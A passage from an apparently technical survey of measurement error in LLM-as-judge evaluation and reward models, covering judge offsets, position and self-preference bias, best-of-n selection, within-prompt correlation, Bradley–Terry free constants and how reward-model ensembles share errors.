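For someone comparing two systems, a difference in points is more useful than a reliability coefficient. Each system's average has its own error, so the variance of the difference is twice the error variance. The smallest observed difference that would count as significant at the usual 5 percent level is therefore

*1.96 × √(2 × error variance)*

Anand calls this the minimum detectable difference. A true difference of this size would reach significance only about half the time. On a scale of 0 to 5, with one judge, one run and 30 questions, it is 0.63 points on MT-Bench and between 0.58 and 1.24 across the four sets. With MT-Bench's full 80 questions it falls to 0.54. Even with unlimited questions it would be 0.47, because adding questions doesn't reduce the system-by-judge variance.

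When a program can check the answers, the error has no such floor. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that a model's lead on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must be 12 percentage points to be distinguishable from noise if we treat the two models' results as separate samples. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging many attempts at each problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. With an LLM judge, the same steps reduce only the part of the error that comes from questions and responses.

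Anand also collected the improvements that published papers reported on judged benchmarks. The 60 that could be converted to the 0–5 scale had a median of 0.28 points. Seventeen of them were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17, and all were below the 0.54 that Anand calculates for MT-Bench's 80 questions.

These improvements may still be real, but differences this small don't establish that another judge's scores would show the same improvement. The threshold comes from the general instruction and the nine-judge panel, and a better protocol or better judges would lower it. It also describes a typical pair among 42 varied systems, whereas a paper often compares a model with a modified version of itself. A judge's preferences for those two models may be similar enough to largely cancel.

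Confidence intervals based only on the spread of scores between questions don't account for the error from relying on one judge. Adding questions narrows these intervals without reducing that error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found in simulations that such intervals contain the true value less often as the number of items grows. In a task where LLMs rated political ideology, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so 49 percent of the time. Accounting for judges, prompts and the other choices in the pipeline raised this to 93 percent.

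Adding questions to a benchmark reduces some forms of judge disagreement more than others. Messing had three LLMs grade 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, as safe or unsafe, using five versions of the prompt and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each. Disagreement about which particular responses were safe made up 43.9 percent of the variance, while prompt wording accounted for less than 5 percent. Doubling the number of responses would cut the variance of the overall result by 38.7 percent, while using one judge instead of three would more than double it. Disagreement about single responses averages out over a long benchmark. It becomes a system-by-judge interaction only to the extent that it consistently favors or disfavors the same system.

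### Asking which answer is better

Many benchmarks show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Anand tested this format by comparing 12 systems with the same baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions. Four judges made each comparison twice in each order. After Anand discarded incomplete data and averaged the two orders, the variance of the win rates was 0.0801 between systems and 0.0011 for the system-by-judge interaction. The single-judge ceiling is therefore 0.0801/0.0812, or 0.986.

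The estimate is based on only 11 systems with complete data, and its 95 percent interval is 0.934 to 1.000. Two of the systems were 2023 models easy to tell apart from the rest. Without them, the ceiling was 0.954 with the system shown first and 0.974 with the baseline shown first, and the lower bound was 0.824.

Anand argues that even these lower bounds exceed every ceiling from scoring answers one at a time. That is true for the nine-judge panel, but the six current judges had ceilings of up to 0.929. The two experiments also used different numbers of systems, questions and judges. The small experiment supports the narrower conclusion that one judge can reliably rank quite different systems when it compares their answers. It can't show how much of the improvement over scoring comes from the comparison itself.

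One judge may also be unable to separate similar systems even when the ceiling is high. Win rates in the experiment ranged from 10 to 87 percent, which makes the system variance large. But with a system-by-judge variance of 0.0011, the smallest difference one judge can detect is still 9.2 percentage points, even with unlimited questions. Anand puts this minimum at 9.8 points for the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, and at 7.1 with a second judge.

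The median of 53 published improvements in win rate was 7.0 points, and 70 percent of them were below the single-judge threshold for a benchmark of normal length. Anand attributes this to the limited number of questions, but according to the experiment's figures, most of the error at 805 questions comes from the judge.

Comparisons also introduce position bias. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, which is more than the median published improvement. If a benchmark always puts the baseline second, every system gets the average advantage, so it cancels like an offset. But the advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a high of 25, and this variation does not cancel. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results balances the advantage for each system.

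Balancing the order of the answers can discard a lot of information when the judge is poor. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models from 2024 as judges and found that 55.4 percent of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. Randomness alone can't explain a rate above 50 percent, because if a judge picks one answer with probability *p* whatever the order, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than a half. These judges often chose by position. Awuni and colleagues count a reversed pair as a tie, which removes the preference for a position along with any real preference between the answers.

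### When different judges score different systems

Offsets cancel only if every system faces the same judges. A public leaderboard grows over years, and whoever adds a new system may not have access to the original judge or may prefer a cheaper one. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, designed a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems to allow for this. Five judges scored 53 configurations, each of them a model with a particular setting for how long it thinks, apart from one group of people working with AI. The researchers converted the scores, which run from 0 to 1, into log-odds and fitted the model

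*log-odds of score = discrimination × (ability − difficulty) + judge offset*

Discrimination is how sharply scores on a problem rise with ability. The offsets, which add up to zero, are +0.56 logits for Gemini 3 Flash, +0.49 for Gemma 4 31B, −0.21 for GPT-5.4 Mini, −0.30 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and −0.54 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The most lenient judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and the harshest, Claude 4.5 Haiku, are 1.10 logits apart.

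Judge offsets make little difference to rankings if one judge scores everything. When Patel and colleagues fitted the model to each judge separately, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.996, and no published configuration's rank varied by more than five places across the judges. Mixing judges can distort the rankings. Without a correction, Gemini 3 Flash overestimates a system's ability by 0.36 on average, and Claude 4.5 Haiku underestimates it by 0.35. The combined error of 0.71 is smaller than 1.10 because ability and scores are on different scales, but it would still move GPT-5.4 with high thinking from ninth place to nineteenth if Claude scored it and Gemini scored every other system.

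Subtracting the known offset solves most of this. After it is subtracted, the scores from any one of the five judges recover the joint ability estimates with an average error of 0.10 to 0.16, and no configuration moves more than three places in the ranking. A sixth judge would first have to score the same problems so that the researchers could estimate its offset. Offsets from another benchmark can't be used instead, because a judge's leniency can change between benchmarks. Among Zhu and colleagues' judges, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

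GIM's judges seem to have shown little bias toward particular systems, possibly because of the scoring method. About two thirds of the problems have a checklist of specific criteria, typically six, and the rest have a single correct answer. The systems also cover a wide range of ability, which makes any ranking more stable.

Developers can also exploit a free choice of judge. In a simulation based on the ratings of political ideology, Messing estimated that a developer who tries ten evaluation set-ups and reports the best score gains 0.26 points on a five-point scale without improving the system. Judges' offsets made up 73 percent of the exploitable variance. Averaging three judges reduced the gain by 30 percent, while averaging eight versions of the prompt with one judge reduced it by only 12 percent. If the benchmark used the same judge for everybody, developers could no longer gain from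 offsets, but they could still choose the version of their system that this judge happens to score highest.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers or those of models from its family. It is the system-by-judge interaction when the system and the judge are related. A judge that gives its own answers the highest scores doesn't necessarily show self-preference, since it may be the best system.

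A judge can give itself a higher score than other judges give it without having a self-preference. In the five-by-five table, Qwen ranks last on the panel's average but ties for first when it is the judge. After adjusting for the system and judge averages, Qwen's score for itself is 1.15 points too high, which Zhu and colleagues consider consistent with self-preference. But Qwen gave all five systems scores between 7.87 and 8.02. A judge that gave every system the same score would be 1.09 points too generous to Qwen by the same measure, so almost all of the apparent self-preference could come from failing to recognize the weakest answers.

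*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish self-preference from an inability to recognize mistakes on hard questions. It compares how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often the same judge prefers a similarly inferior answer from another model of about the same ability. A judge that only fails to recognize mistakes should make both errors equally often, so only the excess of the first rate over the second counts as self-preference.

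Awuni and colleagues show how much a judge's apparent self-preference depends on the comparison used to measure it. Four judges compared answers from four model families, and each judge's support for a family is the share of comparisons that the family won, with ties counted as half. The Qwen judge gave its own family 0.620 and the others an average of 0.460, an apparent self-preference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave its own family 0.497 and the others 0.501, so it showed almost no apparent self-preference. These differences mostly reflect quality, since Qwen was the strongest family and Yi the weakest. Comparing different judges' support for the same family removes the effect of quality. The other three judges gave Qwen 0.544 and Yi 0.421, so both families got 7.6 percentage points more from their own judge. The figure was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

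Human preferences on a subset of the answers did not account for the judges' preference for their own family's answers. The judges could predict the text of those answers better than other text, and adjusting for this familiarity reduced the preference by 61 percent, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it.

Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, found that self-preference can change with the instructions. Four open models wrote treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, and the same models scored all the recommendations out of 100. In half of the sessions, the judge had a checklist written for the particular patient. These are the differences between each judge's average score for its own recommendations and for the other models':

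| Judge | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | +3.62 | +6.40 |
| Gemma-4 | +0.89 | −4.38 |
| Qwen-3.5 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Nemotron | +1.77 | +0.54 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that Gemma applies the checklist more critically to its own work. But the table shows the gap between a judge's score for itself and its scores for other systems, which reflects quality as well as self-preference. The comparison of Qwen and Yi was misleading for the same reason. Gemma's recommendations scored below Qwen's on every question when judges had the checklist, and above them when they didn't. Gemma's gap may therefore have changed sign only because judges using the checklist found weaknesses in its recommendations.

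The study's estimates of each model's average score can be used to roughly correct the self-preference figures for the sessions without a checklist. GLM had seemed to favor itself most, but this was mainly because its recommendations were good and scored well with all judges. Correcting for that reduces its self-preference from 3.6 points to about 1. Nemotron's and Qwen's recommendations scored lower than average, so the correction raises Nemotron's self-preference to nearly 4 points and gives Qwen, which had seemed neutral, a modest preference of about 2. Gemma's is close to zero.

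Judges may also favor work because it is presented as their own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so that style could not reveal the author. When the judges weren't told who had made a selection, controlling for quality and severity eliminated self-preference and left a small effect in the opposite direction. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Removing authors' names is a simple precaution, though it can't stop a judge from favoring familiar text.

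Self-preference explains only a small part of why judges favor different systems. In Anand's data, it accounted for between 0.8 and 4.8 percent of the system-by-judge variance. Barring models from judging themselves would leave almost all of that variance in place, so the ceiling for a single judge would remain.

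## Choosing the best of several responses

A benchmark averages scores over many prompts, so a judge's odd scores for individual responses largely cancel out. Developers also use judges to pick the answer a user sees. In best-of-n selection, a model writes *n* responses to one prompt, a judge scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Each choice depends on a few scores for a single prompt, so there is little averaging to cancel the odd ones.

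### An offset for the judge and an offset for the prompt

Choosing the best of several responses depends only on the differences between their scores, so the judge's offset cancels when one judge scores them all. Prompts can have offsets too. A judge may give high scores to every answer to an easy question and low scores to every answer to a hard one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write this offset as a constant *c(x)* added to all the scores for prompt *x*. It also cancels, because it is the same for every response to that prompt.

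The difference between the two offsets matters when someone validates the judge. The usual check is to correlate its scores with trusted reference scores across all the responses to all the prompts. A judge's offset doesn't affect that correlation, but prompt offsets can change it a great deal. Suppose two judges score two responses to each of three prompts:

| Response | Reference | Judge D | Judge E |
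|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, first | 90 | 85 | 60 |
| Easy prompt, second | 80 | 85 | 50 |
| Medium prompt, first | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| Medium prompt, second | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| Hard prompt, first | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| Hard prompt, second | 40 | 45 | 50 |

Judge D's scores track the difficulty of each prompt exactly but are the same for both responses, so the choice between them is random. Its picks will average 65 on the reference scale. Judge E gives every prompt the same pair of scores, but the better response always gets the higher one, so its picks average 70, the best possible result. The usual check, correlation with the reference, would still favor Judge D, because its correlation is 0.96 and Judge E's is 0.29.

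Judge E's correlation would rise to 1 if its scores were 30 points higher on the easy prompt, 10 points higher on the medium one and 10 points lower on the hard one, but the judge would still choose the same responses.

### Splitting the correlation

The covariance of two sets of scores is the average product of their distances from their own means. Each distance has two parts: how far the prompt's average is from the overall average, and how far the response's score is from the prompt's average. Multiplying the judge's two parts by the reference's two parts gives four products. Two of these combine a prompt-level distance with a response-level one. The prompt-level distance is the same for every response to a prompt, and the response-level distances sum to zero within the prompt, so these two products cancel. That leaves

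*covariance = covariance of the prompt averages + average covariance within prompts*

For Judge D, the two terms are 266.7 and 0. For Judge E, they are 0 and 25. Dividing by the standard deviations turns this into a formula for the overall correlation *r*:

*r = r*<sub>between</sub> *× √(b*<sub>judge</sub> *× b*<sub>reference</sub>*) + r*<sub>within</sub> *× √(w*<sub>judge</sub> *× w*<sub>reference</sub>*)*

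Here *b* is the share of a scorer's variance that lies between prompts, and *w* is the share within prompts. Best-of-n selection depends only on *w*.

Machine translation has a real counterpart to Judge D. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 automatic metrics with expert ratings of English-to-German translations. One metric uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. It still ranked thirteenth, with an overall correlation of 0.262 with the experts, even though its correlation among translations of the same sentence was zero.

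Even among serious metrics, the one with the highest overall correlation may not be the best at comparing translations of the same sentence. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) reports Chinese-to-English results in which the metric with the highest overall correlation (0.585) ranked third on within-sentence correlation (0.397). The metric with the highest within-sentence correlation (0.412) ranked eighth overall.

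### An audit of 5,000 choices

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the problem for an LLM judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate responses. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. Landesberg measured the judge's usefulness by how much of the possible gain it captured:

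*recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of best responses − quality of random picks)*

The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept, but the correlation among responses to the same prompt was 0.27. Recovery was 21 percent. The judge picked the best of four responses 31.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for a random pick.

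Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. By the formula, agreement within prompts therefore contributes only about 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good answers. A judge with the same agreement between prompts that chose at random among the responses to each prompt would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one that agreed perfectly with the reference within prompts would reach only about 0.63.

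The within-prompt correlation, *r*<sub>within</sub>, predicts recovery much better. It equals recovery if scores within a prompt follow a normal distribution and never tie. In that case, a response that the judge scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, *r*<sub>within</sub> standard deviations above average in quality, so the judge's top pick achieves that fraction of the best response's advantage. The predicted recovery here is 27 percent, not far above the actual 21 percent.

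Both measures depend on which responses the judge chooses from. Landesberg's data include a fifth, deliberately bad response to each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2 percent, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four.

### Ties

The judge gave both responses the same score in about 67 percent of pairs. In a subset of 500 prompts, at least two responses tied for the top score 99 percent of the time, so the final choice among them was random.

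The judge repeats one score too often, and this is a larger problem than the coarseness of its scores. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, found that 61 percent of the judge's scores in a public sample of data from Landesberg's project were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg blames the coarseness, since the judge used only about 20 of the 101 values available. But if a judge spread its scores evenly over 20 values, two unrelated scores would match only 5 percent of the time. In Landesberg's simulation, moving from a continuous scale to 20 steps reduced recovery only from 57.6 to 54.9 percent.

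A finer scale may not help a judge like this. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that moving from 9 to 99 possible scores greatly reduced ties for most methods that produce whole-number scores, but not for the method that takes the judge's most likely score. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, worked better. When Landesberg similarly averaged five scores per response, ties for first place fell from 99 to 29 percent of prompts, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points. Ties remain common even with newer judges. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings per response, and 27 percent of pairs within prompts still tied with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 36 percent with Claude Haiku 5.5.

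Choosing at random between two tied responses loses little if they are nearly equal in quality. In Sood's small sample of 49 pairs, the judge tied on 12 of 14 pairs from the same model with the same instructions, but on only 2 of 20 pairs in which one response was deliberately bad.

### Asking the judge to compare

Showing the judge two responses together makes it harder to avoid a decision. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs that already had separate scores:

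| Method | Ties | Correct when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

Both recovery figures equal twice the share of correct choices minus one, with a tie counted as half correct, so we can estimate how much of the improvement comes from breaking ties. If direct comparison had reduced ties to 3.9 percent but stayed at 75.2 percent accuracy, recovery would have been about 48 percent. Better accuracy accounts for the remaining rise of about 13 points. Among pairs that had tied even though the reference preferred one response, direct comparison chose that response 78.5 percent of the time. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad response, and these raise both recovery figures.

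Direct comparison gave mixed results for choosing among four responses. On 3,741 prompts, combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 percent, but hardly any of these prompts had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran complete tournaments on fewer prompts, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. Recovery fell from 26.2 to 12.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8 to 68.6 percent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The tournaments also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, but they give no reason to run a full tournament.

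### Where the reference scores come from

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes the dataset this audit draws on. The reference scores are GPT-5's ratings of each response from 0 to 100, not the human votes Chatbot Arena is known for. The 21 percent is therefore a share of the gain in GPT-5's ratings, which may differ from what users would prefer.

GPT-5 also rated each response only once, and its scores are somewhat random. The highest of four noisy scores is partly luck, so the reference scores overstate how much better the best response is. Even a judge that knew the true quality of every response would not reach 100 percent recovery. The noise matters most for candidates of similar quality, such as the two from the same model with the same instructions.

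The two papers identify different models as the judge. Landesberg names GPT-5, in the same version that produced the reference scores, and gives its temperature as zero. Landesberg and Narayan name the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano and report that GPT-5 could not run at temperature zero. GPT-5 is also an unlikely source of the main scores because it recovered 79.8 percent in the small tournament study. If the main scores came from GPT-4.1-nano and the direct comparisons from GPT-5, the rise from 21.1 to 61.2 percent reflects a stronger judge as well as a different question. GPT-5 would also have been checked against its own ratings. The tournaments would then be a fairer test of direct comparison, because the same model did both the scoring and the comparing, and direct comparison did worse than scoring in them.

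### Other judges and other candidates

The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation does not depend on one judge. Landesberg had five others score responses to a shared set of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
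| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row, as the normal model predicts. GPT-5.2 may lead partly because it is related to the model that produced the reference scores. Correcting the judges' scores with an increasing curve, which an anchor set makes possible, raised their overall correlations by about 23 percent on average. It barely changed recovery, because such a curve never changes which response has the higher score.

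The result also holds with a reference that doesn't depend on an LLM's judgment. On 512 math problems with checkable answers, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30 percent. The gap between the two correlations is smaller here because only 30 percent of the variance in correctness lies between problems.

In practice, the candidates often all come from one model, which makes them harder to tell apart. Landesberg tested this on only 24 prompts and found an overall correlation of 0.70 but recovery of 2.2 percent. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, ran a much larger test in which ten LLM judges each chose among ten responses from the same model to math, coding and instruction-following tasks. Their baseline was the response the model writes when it always takes the most likely next word, rather than a randomly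 chosen response. All ten judges beat random choice on average, but four did worse than this baseline, so using them was worse than using no judge.

Whether a judge looks good enough also depends on where the candidate responses come from. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of one judge differed by only 4 percentage points on a popular benchmark that pairs responses from different models. When choosing among responses from one model, the smaller version achieved 4 percent of the possible improvement over the baseline, and the larger version achieved 18 percent.

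### When the prompt's offset matters

Prompt offsets no longer cancel when a developer selects from a pool of responses to many prompts, such as when keeping the best 30 percent as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with six reward models on 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They estimated each prompt's offset from separately generated responses and subtracted it from the scores. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but it changed between 23 and 50 percent of the selected responses. The average rating of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points because the offsets had favored prompts with better answers.

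Prompt offsets don't always reflect differences in human ratings. On another dataset, human ratings showed almost no variation between prompts, but 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the reward models' scores was between prompts. Such offsets make a judge look worse than it is at choosing among responses to the same prompt, because they lower its overall correlation with human ratings. If 64 percent of the variance in its scores is between prompts, a within-prompt correlation of 0.5 becomes an overall correlation of about 0.5 × √0.36 = 0.3.

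A developer may need one judge to rank responses to the same prompt and another to select responses from a pool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models that differed only in whether they learned each prompt's average rating. The version that didn't learn the averages was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, ordering 76.1 percent of pairs correctly against 75.3 percent for the other version. But when each version selected the top 30 percent of the pool, people had rated its selection 0.12 points lower than the other's.

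## Reward models trained on the same preferences

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons give no evidence about whether one prompt's responses are better than another's, so they leave the models' prompt offsets undetermined. The undetermined offsets cause trouble when developers combine several reward models into an ensemble so that each can correct the others' mistakes. Ensembles correct some mistakes, but reward models trained on the same preferences also share many errors.

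### The constant that training leaves free

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. The model gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r(x, y)*, its reward. The formula turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a labeler prefers the first response:

*probability = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e*<sup>−d</sup>*)*

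Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

*loss = −log σ(reward of preferred response − reward of rejected response)*

If the preferred response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13.

Now add a constant *C(x)* to the reward of every response to prompt *x*. The difference becomes

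*[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)*

Adding the same constant to the rewards of both answers in a comparison doesn't change the loss, so rewards of 103 and 101 fit the comparison exactly as well as rewards of 3 and 1. The constant can be different for every prompt. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair in the data the same way while one scores answers to a cooking question around 5 and the other scores them around −2.

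A neural network can't set each constant separately, because it computes all its rewards with the same weights. But the training comparisons don't determine the constants. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that rewards for different responses are comparable only if similar training comparisons connect the responses or their features.

With only one reward model, the constant *C(x)* is harmless for best-of-n selection and for the standard form of reinforcement learning from human preferences. That method maximizes the policy's average reward minus a penalty, with weight *λ*, for moving away from the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the known ideal solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e*<sup>r/λ</sup>, where *r* is the response's reward. Adding *C(x)* to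 the reward multiplies all of these weights for a prompt by the same number, which cancels when they are rescaled to add up to 1.

### Ensembles need a common zero

A simple ensemble averages its members' rewards. Developers have also tried more cautious rules, such as taking the median or the minimum, or subtracting the standard deviation of the rewards from their mean. The minimum and the subtraction are meant to lower the reward of a response that only one member overrates.

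Suppose reward models A and B both prefer response P to response Q by 2 points, and C prefers Q by 3. The lower half of the table shows the same models after adding 3 to both of A's rewards and subtracting 6 from both of B's, which leaves the training loss unchanged:

| Response | A | B | C | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 3 | 0 | 0.59 |
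| Q | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| P, new constants | 6 | −3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −3 | −2.74 |
| Q, new constants | 4 | −5 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | −5 | −3.36 |

The mean reward is a third of a point higher for P both times, because the constants move both responses' means equally. The choice changes under all three cautious rules. With the new constants, B gives every response its lowest reward, so the minimum is always B's reward, and the median is always C's. The standard deviation mostly measures how far apart the models' zero points are.

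Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this problem by adding a small penalty to the loss for each comparison:

*η × (reward of preferred response + reward of rejected response)²*

They set *η* to 0.01. A model can reduce this penalty to zero without changing its preferences by shifting both rewards by the same amount until they sum to zero. A's rewards become 1 and −1 whether they started at 3 and 1 or at 6 and 4. B's also become 1 and −1, and C's become −1.5 and 1.5. The minimum then selects Q, and the other three rules select P.

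The common zero is only a convention. It gives every pair an average reward of about zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are useless, so it doesn't help a developer compare responses to different prompts. It can also change the choice made by a cautious rule, such as the mean minus the deviation, which favors Q in the top half of the table but P after centering. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as labels for factual accuracy, don't have free constants.

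### Comparing responses to different prompts

Labelers could supply the missing information by comparing responses to different prompts. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), one constraint, such as making all the scores add up to zero, is enough to fix every score if the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through other responses. Comparisons within prompts leave a separate group of responses for each prompt, and each group's scores have their own free constant. The same problem arises when raters have no cases in common. Comparisons across prompts join the groups, which leaves each reward model with a single free constant. A developer can remove it by subtracting the model's average reward on a fixed set of responses.

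*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) also recommends comparing responses to different prompts, but for a different reason. Two responses that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, so labelers often choose the wrong one. If response quality has a standard deviation of 1 and labelers choose the better response with probability *σ(quality difference)*, they are right only 67 percent of the time. With ten times the variance in quality, they are right 84 percent of the time. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more accurate.

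In experiments with two datasets and six language models, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons were better at choosing the best of 500 responses than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was largest when the two responses in each same-prompt pair were close in quality, and it shrank when they were the best and worst of ten.

However, another reward model did the labeling in these experiments. It could compare a cooking answer with a legal one by subtracting two numbers, but people would probably find that comparison harder. If that reward model had learned from same-prompt comparisons, some of its cross-prompt labels would reflect its own arbitrary constants. The experiments show that consistent cross-prompt labels can help, but not that human labelers can provide them.

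### Why selection finds a judge's errors

Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error, also normal with a standard deviation of 1. The average error over all responses is zero, but a response is more likely to get the top score if its error is positive.

The variances of quality and error add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 independent normal values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning response therefore scores 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for how much of this is real:

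*real gain = score above average × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance)*

Here half of the 2.50 is real and half is error, or 1.25 each. A perfect judge would have gained 1.77.

A constant offset cancels, so it contributes to neither part. A reward model has no repeat noise, so the false part comes entirely from case-specific error, some of it unique to the judge and some shared with other judges.

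Averaging several judges reduces only the part they don't share. If the errors of *J* judges each have variance 1 and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the error variance of their average is

*1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J*

For four judges with independent errors, this is 0.25. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.625. The same calculation then gives the results of choosing the best of 16:

| Judges | Error variance | Score above average | Real | False |
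|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| Four, correlation 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.25 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |

Four independent judges remove more than two thirds of the false gain. If the correlation between judges is 0.5, four judges remove less than a third, and even an unlimited number would remove less than half.

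The judges' own scores overstate the gain, because error that the judges share looks like quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that shared error can't be separated from quality using those scores alone. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of each judge's error variance is common to all four. The quality variance would then appear to be 1.5 instead of 1, and the gain 2.08 instead of 1.39.

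### Twenty-five reward models from the same labels

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested how much reward models differ when trained on the same preferences. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they trained five reward models from each copy, each with a different seed, which made 25 per task at each size. The models are small by current standards, but few later experiments have varied pretraining so cleanly.

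The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries of news articles consistent with the source. On familiar data, the 25 models differed little in accuracy. The largest ones predicted labelers' choices between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4 percent and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points for every task and model size.

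The models diverged on the responses that selection favors. One reward model chose the best of *n* Reddit summaries, and the others then scored its choices. These are the average rewards for the largest models:

| Summaries to choose from | Reward from the choosing model | Reward from models with the same pretraining | Reward from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
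| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model chose among 64 summaries, its own scores showed a gain of 2.21 over a random summary. Scores from models with the same pretraining showed 89 percent of that gain, and scores from models with different pretraining showed 76 percent. The 76 percent figure was the same with 2 or 16 summaries, which fits the normal model above, where the real share of the gain depends on the variances and not on the number of responses. But all 25 models learned from the same labels, and any error they all shared would count as real gain, so the true share was probably lower.

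Two of the largest reward models chose the same summary out of 64 26 percent of the time when they were pretrained with different random seeds, compared with 43 percent when they shared the same pretraining. Changing the seed before pretraining thus affected the models' choices more than changing it afterward, although neither affected accuracy on data similar to the training data. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak.

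### What the ensembles gained

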